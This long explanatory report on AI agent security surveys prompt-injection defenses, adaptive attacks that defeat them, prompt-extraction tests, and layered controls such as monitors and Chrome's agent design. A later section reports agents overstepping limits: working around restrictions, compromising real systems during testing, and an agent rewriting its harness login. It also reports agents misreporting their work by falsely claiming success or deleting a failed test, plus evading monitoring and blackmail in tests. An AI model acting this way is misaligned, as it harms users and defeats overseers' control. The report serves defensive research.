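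Injected instructions are harder to refuse because they often look harmless. "Forward this thread" is a reasonable request from the user but an attack when it comes from the sender of the budget email, so the model has to consider the source. In 2024, OpenAI researchers published a training method for this, the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a web page or tool result. The model is trained on examples where these levels conflict and the correct answer follows the higher one.

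Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, describe two other methods from that period. StruQ marks off the instructions from the data and trains the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction it should ignore. SecAlign adds a wrong answer to each example. If *x* is the input, *y*⁺ the answer to the user and *y*⁻ the answer to the injected instruction, training reduces:

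loss = −log σ(β [log(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds. The loss falls as training makes *y*⁺ more likely and *y*⁻ less likely than they were at the start.

Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, and these methods would have to supply training text for all of it. Shah and colleagues instead train the model's internal state. They take a clean prompt and the same prompt with an injection added, and they reduce the difference between the two at the point where the answer begins:

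loss = Σ ‖*h*(injected prompt) − *h*₀(clean prompt)‖²

The sum runs over every layer of the network and the last few tokens, typically about six, which both prompts share. *h* is the internal state of the model in training, and *h*₀ is that of the original model. If the two states match, the model should answer as if the injection were not there.

Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each of five models. It defeated the unprotected models almost every time. Against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, its success rate fell to 37.0% under the new method and 57.4% under a simpler one that trains the model's outputs. On one set of fixed attacks, the simpler method had looked much better, with 4.4% of attacks succeeding compared with 29.6% under the new method. Neither method withstood the attacker on Gemma-4-E4B. The tests used single prompts and no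 tools, so they provide little evidence of how an agent would fare.

OpenAI trained a similar attacker, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections, and reports using it to train its commercial model GPT-5.6 against them. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed about one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier, on a benchmark of direct injections. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, which is how a stranger would normally reach an agent.

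### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Most published defenses did well in their designers' own tests, which generally used existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of these defenses, adapting their method to each. They repeated a cycle of proposing hostile texts, trying them on the defended system, scoring the results, and using the best texts to write the next batch. They automated this with reinforcement learning, with a genetic algorithm in which a language model rewrites the texts, and with gradients, which require access to the model's internals. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defenses by hand in an online competition.

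| Type | Defense | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Spotlighting (marks text by source) | Above 95% |
| Prompt | Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request after outside text) | Above 95% |
| Prompt | RPO (adds wording optimized against jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (disrupts internal states linked to harmful content) | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
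| Training | MetaSecAlign (a later form of SecAlign) | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden test | MELON | 95% |

The trained defenses did no better than the prompt-based ones. The MetaSecAlign paper reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% in the same setting by changing the attack. Most successful attacks on StruQ and similar defenses imitated a message from the system. A model trained to obey higher-ranked text is still vulnerable to lower-ranked text that imitates it.

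The filters, which are separate classifiers that look for injections, failed for a different reason. One text that got past the Protect AI filter claimed that company policy required logging every calendar change by deleting a tracking file, and it gave the file's number. Nothing in the wording shows that the policy is invented, so a filter strict enough to block this text would also block real office notes.

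MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the calls must have come from the data. An attacker who knew the design got around it by telling the model to disregard the injected instructions if it was summarizing a file. Even when the attacker didn't know the design, the attack succeeded 76% of the time.

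These percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because each defense was tested on its original benchmark, using that benchmark's definition of success. Nasr and colleagues also used a lot of computing power for their attacks, and their attack on the filters had access to the filters' confidence scores. A company that limits attempts and hides scores is harder to attack. None of the twelve defenses checks tool calls against fixed rules, so the study doesn't provide evidence against that approach.

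Nasr and colleagues also leave some hope for training. They point out that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers generated new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had used. StruQ and MetaSecAlign learned mostly from attacks prepared in advance, whereas the way GPT-Red was used to train GPT-5.6 is much closer to the approach that worked for images. An automated attacker will still miss attacks that people find. On a selected set of cases, the genetic algorithm succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly finds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which works by deceiving people.

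### Secrets in the prompt

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test of a narrower question. They put three secrets, such as a database ID, in the instructions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model made ten attempts per round to extract them and learned from each round's results. A response scored 0.3 for every secret it contained, 0.1 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each passage it copied from the instructions. The table shows how long each of the nine configurations lasted before a response scored at least 0.9.

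| Configuration | Rounds before a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| No defense | 9 |
| Screening of the user's input by fixed patterns and a model | 39 |
| Rules against revealing credentials | 49 |
| Markers around the user's input | 84 |
| Labels that rank the instructions above the user's input | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the input | 277 |
| All defenses except the output filter | Not reached in 500 |
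| Output filter alone | Not reached in 500 |
| All defenses | Not reached in 500 |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any response containing part of the instructions. The two configurations that used it leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. Most of the other configurations had seemed to work well after 25 rounds. The defense with security rules on both sides had a worst score of 0.05 at that point but eventually reached 0.95, which is a good reason to distrust short tests.

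Deep and colleagues conclude that a model cannot protect itself and that application code must protect it. Their data support this less firmly than they suggest. Both the filter and the scoring look for exact matches, so a response that spelled out a secret letter by letter or in code would have passed the filter and counted as safe, as the researchers acknowledge. The combination without a filter leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its worst score was 0.1, which is too low to include even one secret. The "instruction hierarchy" they tested was only a label in the prompt, not the training method of the same name, and they had switched off Gemini's safety filters, so the experiment is mainly evidence about prompts. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

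The paper also reports tests of three models with their normal safeguards but no added defense. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its peak score of 0.9. But each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have lasted longer because it was a weaker attacker. The safest lesson from the paper is to keep passwords and keys out of the prompt.

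### How much the choice of model matters

Models differ greatly in how often they attempt forbidden actions. Mellafe Zuvic reports a comparison of 27 models, each of which read hostile text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Attempts counted even if something would have stopped them. The 12 cheaper models, which a company might use for large volumes of work, attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it, while GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air always did.

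The averages come without margins of error, and both groups contain models far from the mean, so price is a rough guide at best. One person wrote all the scenarios, and each had only a single turn. Still, separate tests by Mellafe Zuvic show why the wording was important. With a crude injection, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Large looked almost perfectly safe, attempting the forbidden action in 0% and 2.7% of trials. When the injected text tied the same action to the user's task, the rates rose to 57.1% and 45.9%.

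Public benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 57.7% to zero simply by having a language model remove suspicious text from tool results before they reached GPT-4o. They took this as a sign that the attacks in current benchmarks are too weak. They also found errors in how some benchmarks score results. Agent Security Bench, for example, records a successful attack whenever the agent calls a planted tool, even if the tool does something harmless.

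The developers' own figures are hard to compare because each company measures something different. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and gave a robustness score instead of an attack success rate. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. In coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's report.

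Some of the best figures also reflect safeguards outside the model. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, summarized by VentureBeat, 31.5% of attempts against the model succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. The rate without safeguards had been 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6, so training had helped, but the added safeguards accounted for the larger reduction in the finished product.

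PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* lets readers compare companies. PromptArmor, a security vendor, inserted attacks modeled on real incidents into long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. The attackers' goals included stealing data and installing ransomware. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
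| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error are too wide to separate neighboring models in the upper rows, and GPT-6.2 is not on the list. The fall from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra agrees with OpenAI's account. GPT-5.6's strong results on direct injections need qualifying, because it gave way to a third of these attacks. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, and it built the benchmark so that attacks would often succeed against frontier models. Even so, the best models now resist most of the attacks that defeat many of their competitors, though none resists them all.

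### What repetition does to a low rate

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In Anthropic's 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If every attempt had that same independent chance, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%.

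The prediction is too high because the attempts are not independent. Some situations are easy to exploit and others are very hard, so a failed attempt suggests that the situation is a hard one and that the next attempt will probably fail too. If 63% of the situations are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success at each attempt, and the other 37% are completely safe, the expected success rate after n attempts is 0.63 × (1 − 0.925ⁿ).

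| Attempts | If all attempts were independent | With 63% of situations vulnerable | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The close fit does not prove that the situations divide so neatly, since two adjustable numbers can match three measurements in many ways. Some of the 37% might also have given way after a thousand attempts. But any mix of more and less vulnerable situations makes the curve level off. The 4.7% average then describes hardly any real situation, and an attacker who can choose where to attack will choose the vulnerable ones.

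Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same pattern, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 99% by the 24th. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards.

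Opus 4.6 also did well in a public test with email. Willison (2026) describes an assistant running on the model that held a secret and was instructed, in a short prompt, never to reveal credentials or run commands because an email asked it to. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had obtained the secret. Willison, who has long been skeptical of defenses that rely on the model, thinks the developers' training is making these attacks much harder. But the results for Opus 4.6 show that resistance depends heavily on the setting, so a good result with email is weak evidence of how the same model would do in a browser.

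### Harm through text and cases no rule foresaw

However often it fails, training addresses harms that the other two approaches do little to prevent. For example, neither withholding a tool nor restricting recipients would prevent the false total in the summary of the budget email. Mellafe Zuvic says that ScopeGate cannot make a model's written answers safe.

A program could check a total if the figures were in a table, but not whether a summary of a contract leaves out the clause that matters or whether medical advice is dangerous for a particular patient. If a sentence in the contract is addressed to the model and not to the reader, the model has to recognize that and still summarize the contract.

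Even systems designed not to trust the model depend on its training. In CaMeL and FIDES, a quarantined model writes summaries, and their accuracy depends on how that model was trained. Using a smaller model for this would help privacy, but Mellafe Zuvic's comparison suggests that cheaper models are often the easiest to mislead.

Judgment also matters when the user is the source of the danger. Suppose a user asks an assistant to write to an elderly relative over several weeks and persuade the relative to distrust the rest of the family and sign over a house. The relative is in the user's contacts, the user has authorized every message, and no message contains anything secret, so an action policy would allow them all. A rule could block this exact scheme only if someone had thought of it in advance. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles such cases better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including those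 where the danger lies in the wider context and not in an explicit request.

There is much less evidence about these harms than about tool calls. Ordinary code can check whether a payment went out, but only a person or another model can judge whether advice was harmful. Nasr and colleagues found that models used as judges can be unreliable and are open to the same kinds of attack as the models they assess. The best argument for relying on training here is therefore the lack of an alternative, rather than evidence that it works well.

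### Needless refusals

A model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in coding tests on cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Harmful and harmless requests can be identical, as when a criminal and a company's own security tester both ask for a program that exploits a particular flaw. The model cannot check who is asking.

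Because most users are honest, even a low rate of needless refusals can produce more mistaken refusals than correct ones. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are malicious. A model that refuses 95% of those and 2% of the rest will make 9.5 correct refusals and about 20 mistaken ones. An agent may also refuse by mistake halfway through a job, leaving some files changed and others not.

Resistance to injection can also make an agent ignore instructions in a file that the user wants it to follow. Shah and colleagues found that on one model, Phi-4-reasoning, the training method that defended better also made the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

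A better model can reduce this trade-off because it can detect differences between requests that a cruder one misses. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is both safer with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones than GPT-5.6 Sol. But even a better model cannot use facts it does not have, so developers sometimes control who gets access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can serve defense or attack.

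### Why training gives no guarantee

OpenAI trains its models to recognize injections and still calls robustness "a hard, open problem." Part of the difficulty is that nobody can confirm from a model's weights that it will always refuse, whereas anyone can read ScopeGate's code and confirm that it will deny a payment to an unlisted account, whatever an email contains. Developers therefore have to rely on tests, and there are far more possible emails than anyone can test. According to Nasr and colleagues, the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken."

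Even a perfect record, such as the 6,000 failed emails, establishes little. If the attempts were independent and equally skilled, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.05%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, another 6,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that the risk of at least one success in a thousand attempts is no more than 1%, a tester would need about 300,000 failures in a row. The next attacker may also be more skilled than any of the testers, and the developer may replace the model before the test is finished.

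People who can alter the model have an easier way to get past its refusals. Shah and colleagues found that, after they trained a model against jailbreaks, a single direction in its internal states largely controlled whether it refused. Subtracting that direction made the model comply again. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, unlike an outsider who sends the agent an email.

For a payment, checking the account number can provide a guarantee that trained refusals can't. No equivalent check exists for whether a summary is honest, so users of summaries can only hope for a lower failure rate. It therefore matters a great deal whether a model misleads its reader in one attack out of three or one out of forty, even though neither rate is safe against an attacker who keeps trying.

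## What if the danger comes from the agent and not from an attacker?

Most security tests of agents assume an honest model and an outsider who deceives it. But an agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking. It may make a mistake while trying to do what its user wants, or it may get around a restriction to finish the task. Defenses that keep an outsider's text from steering the agent may help little in either case.

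### Mistakes made in good faith

Microsoft has described what it learned from a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Four failures led the company to redesign the agent, and none involved an attacker.

In one case, the agent found a credential left in a customer's code repository. It repeated the credential in its report and stored a copy in memory, with a note warning against its use. This put the credential in two more places, where nobody would think to look when replacing old keys.

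In another, the agent had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. After the third check, the logging service became unavailable. The agent should have stopped, but it matched the situation to a past case in which a shutdown had been safe, and it shut the machine down. It had the authority to do this, so checking its permissions would have revealed nothing wrong.

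These two mistakes call for different remedies. Once the model has read a secret, it can repeat it anywhere, so the best protection is to withhold it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before they reach the model. For the shutdown, the harness could apply a rule on evidence:

allow shutdown ⇔ *c*₁ ∧ *c*₂ ∧ *c*₃ ∧ *c*₄ ∧ *c*₅

Each *c* is true only if trusted software has recorded that the check passed for this machine during this run. When the logging service fails, *c*₄ and *c*₅ stay false, and the harness denies the shutdown even if the agent has a memory of a similar case.

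Such a rule works only if every shutdown goes through it. In Microsoft's case, the command ran through a path that the approval policy didn't check. The company now lets the agent read freely, requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions. It is also building a separate guard that would judge each action by the operation, the target and the evidence, so that low-risk changes could proceed without approval. Microsoft calls this guard the least settled part of its design.

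### Working around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its page-fetching tool.

Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). When Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping." During a researcher's statistics project, for example, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

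Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a police page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a made-up tip. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, which would make this a good-faith mistake. A fixed policy based on the same instructions would also have allowed the submission.

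In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed more serious cases, in which their models had reached real-world systems during safety testing (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its own models. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic faulted the models for recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

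Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same tool results to separate copies of the model without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic also edited the evidence in the original record and reran the model from points within it. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved almost the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

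Claude Opus 4.7 responded better. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered that company. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now says that it should not have relied on those statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Observers can also make the opposite error. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, discusses users' claims that Claude is silently sabotaging their projects and argues that unwanted initiative can look like sabotage. He adds that a model's apology is not evidence of anything. A defense is therefore much more useful if it works even when nobody knows the model's motive.

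### Checks that ignore the motive

A deterministic check denies a forbidden call whatever led the model to make it. With *A*(*P*) again standing for the calls that policy *P* allows, the guarantee is:

for every model *M* and every context *x*, if *M* requests call *a* after reading *x* and *a* runs, then *a* ∈ *A*(*P*)

The guarantee covers every model, including a mistaken, reckless or malicious one. Mellafe Zuvic argues this for ScopeGate by comparing an injected instruction with a backdoor, which is harmful behavior that someone has planted in a model's weights to be set off by a trigger phrase. Finding backdoors is an unsolved problem, but a backdoor that tries to change a payout account produces the same tool call as a hostile email, and ScopeGate denies the call in both cases.

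A monitor that reads the model's reasoning lacks this independence. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, those that review written reasoning afterward caught all but the Mythos 5 case, where the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behavior reliably. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. These monitors still rely on judgment, whereas a rule that allows connections only to listed addresses works the same way regardless of how the model interprets its surroundings.

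Some defenses outside the model still depend on the model's motive. The labels in CaMeL and FIDES can show that no stranger influenced a decision, but not that the decision was sound. Keeping hostile text away from a reckless planner doesn't make it less reckless, although the rules on who may receive which data still apply. A planner trying to leak a secret could also write a program that exploits CaMeL's side channels, which would be hard for an outsider to arrange through an email.

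Even a perfect check leaves the agent free to misuse the actions it allows. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe misrepresentation of success, and about 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, and some merged code into the main version without authorization. A harness can prevent an unauthorized merge by getting approval directly from the reviewer instead of accepting the agent's word. False reports are harder to prevent. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then told the user the tests had been converted.

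### Hiding things from an agent that searches

An enforced tool menu also works regardless of the model's motive. It held against the scripted agent in Iyer and Babu's tests, and an agent with its own reasons for wanting a missing tool would do no better. But a persistent agent may look for another way to get the same result. Microsoft recently found that its agent could carry out a blocked action through a different channel that bypassed the checks.

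Hidden data is harder to protect from the agent itself than from an outside attacker. An outsider usually has to trick the agent into finding a secret, whereas a persistent agent can search for it directly over hundreds of steps. In one of the October cases, Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them. An agent can also work out hidden facts from what it is allowed to read, or learn that something exists because it is refused access to it.

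Sterling's proof still applies to such an agent because it doesn't depend on the agent's intentions. But the proof covers only data outside the slice the agent can observe, and an agent that finds a new data source enlarges that slice. The designer therefore has to put secrets where no search can reach them, not just leave them out of the prompt.

Microsoft does this with credentials. Programs in the agent's working environment receive a handle, a placeholder that has no value elsewhere. When the agent makes an approved call, a proxy outside that environment replaces the handle with a real credential. Each handle works once, for one operation at one destination. The agent won't find a reusable key anywhere in its environment, but it can still misuse its access within an approved call.

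### Training as cause and remedy

Trained refusal depends on the model's motives, so a model whose training has instilled the wrong ones cannot be relied on to refuse its own harmful plans. Reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task properly, can lead to such motives. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model trained on real coding environments from Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of these things.

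Anthropic uses the term agentic misalignment for when a model acts on its own motivation against the user's instructions, for example to protect another model. In 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. The September assessment found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, so those incidents are evidence of excessive persistence, not hidden goals.

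Training also largely determines what an agent does after a denial. A check can block a call, but the model then chooses whether to stop, ask the user or try another route. The harness can take away that choice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task is reasonable after an attempted escape, but an agent that had to stop after every denial would be much less useful, since many denials result from small mistakes it could correct.

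There is some evidence that better training makes agents less reckless. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

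It is unclear how well the 30% predicts behavior in real use. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which in this case it was. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was true or false.

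Tests can also give false reassurance. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as in the incidents, because it had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation and reality. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic does not consider alignment training enough on its own, at least in the short term.

### Keeping the harness out of reach

A policy check's guarantee depends on the agent being unable to change the check. In Mellafe Zuvic's threat model, the attacker controls text but cannot alter the framework, the tools or the policy, and the policy stays fixed during the conversation. This is a reasonable assumption about a stranger who sends an email, but a much less safe one about an agent that can edit files and run programs on the same computer as the harness.

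Microsoft's first design put the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code written by the model on one machine. During an early test, the agent's token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, expired. The agent studied the harness's source code, reconstructed the login process, asked a researcher to complete it and saved the new tokens for later use. The harness was supposed to decide what authority the agent received, but the agent had replaced that part of it. Another check on the same machine would not have solved the problem, because the agent could have read, changed or stopped that check too.

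An agent that can change its policy has more authority than the policy appears to give it. If a call in *A*(*P*) can replace *P* with a new policy *P*′, the agent can eventually make any call in:

*A*(*P*) ∪ *A*(*P*′)

Suppose a policy limits payments to $1,000 but stores the limit in a file that the agent may edit. The agent raises the limit to $100,000 and then pays $50,000. The check handles both actions correctly, but the original limit no longer applies. A formal proof that the check works would not help, because the proof takes the policy as given.

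Microsoft now runs the agent's tools and code in a separate virtual machine. The agent has full control inside it, but the harness, the policy and the real credentials are outside it, and the network blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them.

This protection depends on correct configuration. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It later reviewed other internal tests and found more misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

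The tools can also change after the designer has approved them. Microsoft found that an MCP server could silently expand what it offered after joining the system, and that the protocol could not detect this. The signed copies that Iyer and Babu propose would reveal a change in a tool's description, but not in the code running on someone else's server.

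## How should the layers be combined?

Every defense described so far has gaps, so designers usually combine several. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the standard advice to use "multiple independent controls at different layers" so that each covers the failures of the others. Whether this works depends mostly on how independent the controls are.

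If layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m*ᵢ, and the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all *n* of them with probability:

*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the case for layering rests on multiplying the layers' miss rates. This calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently. Three independent layers that each miss 5% of attacks would together let through 0.05³ = 0.0125%, or one attack in 8,000. But if one attack in a hundred defeats all three, together they let through at least 1%, or 80 times as much, even though each may still miss only 5% when tested alone. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would not stop any of that 1%.

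### Why layers fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on agent actions miss the same cases. Yang used 560 actions that a check should block to compare a set of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in an action's text, with several language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Each misses alone | Both would miss, if independent | Both missed |
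|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

Here *P* is the share of cases that every layer missed, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two judges in the table are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with one judge are equivalent to about 2.1. The three layers that share a 1% weakness are equivalent to about 1.5. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

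These results don't show that fixed rules are always a good second layer, because a check can fail independently of the others and still catch very little. Nobody in the test tried to evade the rules, and their developers had tuned them on some of the cases. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-computing cases they were not written for. On another team's collection of dangerous commands, every check missed most cases, and the rules and the judges were only about halfway to independence.

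Improving one layer's score may also do nothing for the combined system. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell by a fifth, but the combination caught no additional dangerous actions because the judges were already catching the cases that the new rules covered.

Models fail together partly because they read the same text. If a second model reviews the budget email to see whether the assistant should obey it, the sentence that persuaded the first model may persuade the second. Shim and colleagues tested a defense in which the agent must check who is asking, request consent from the person concerned, and wait for the reply before it discloses anything. The attacks this procedure was built to resist extracted at most 3.0% of the protected items, but three new ones extracted between 43.8% and 75.6%. In one of these, an outsider gives the agent a page that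 mixes true and false records about someone and asks it to clean the page up. The outsider can then tell which records are true because the agent refuses to delete them. The agent doesn't treat this as a request for information, so it never starts the procedure. All the steps depend on that one judgment, so against this attack they amount to a single layer.

Some attacks are also harder than others for any defense to stop. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven jailbreak defenses around an older chat model. When they excluded the strongest defense, most of the correlation between the other six disappeared after they accounted for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model. Replacing one of these six with another defense that looks different may therefore not help.

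Layers can also rely on the same information. If an administrator wrongly marks an outside document as trusted, a layer that hides untrusted data will show the document to the model, and a layer that checks where arguments came from will accept arguments taken from it.

A designer can separate two layers by giving them different evidence and different mechanisms, and by putting the second where the attacker's text can't reach it. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) reports one combination of model and agent software in which the model complied with every attack but the software blocked them all. Such a layer is valuable because it still works when the layer before it has failed completely. *Caging the Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to healthcare. Its four layers isolate each agent, keep raw credentials away from it, limit its network connections and label untrusted text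 in the prompt. The paper treats the labels as the most brittle layer because only they depend on the model following instructions.

An extra layer can make an agent less safe. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) found that several defenses made agents more likely to follow injected instructions, apparently by distracting the model.

### Google's design for agents in Chrome

A browser agent is a hard case because it reads pages written by strangers while logged in to the user's accounts. Browsers normally prevent one site from reading another's data by checking each site's origin, which is roughly its address. An agent that works across several sites can carry data between them, so an attacker who controls the agent may be able to as well.

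Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025) describes Google's answer. Google launched its Chrome agent, auto browse, in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

The design gives each task a set of read-only origins, which the agent may read, and a set of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. If a user asks the agent to add a recipe's ingredients to a shopping cart, the recipe site could be read-only and the shop read-writable. Data from the recipe site could then go only to the shop. If a page contains an advertisement from an origin in neither set, the browser does not send the advertisement to the model.

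The planner can't add an origin to either set itself. It has to propose one to a gating function, which decides whether the origin is relevant to the task and never receives web content. A fixed rule also blocks any web address the model writes unless it is a known public one, because an invented address could contain private data.

After the planner proposes an action, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the page that led to it. If it vetoes the action, it returns the reason to the planner, and after repeated failures the planner can hand control back to the user.

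| Component | What it works from | Can a hostile page address it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's request and the pages | Yes |
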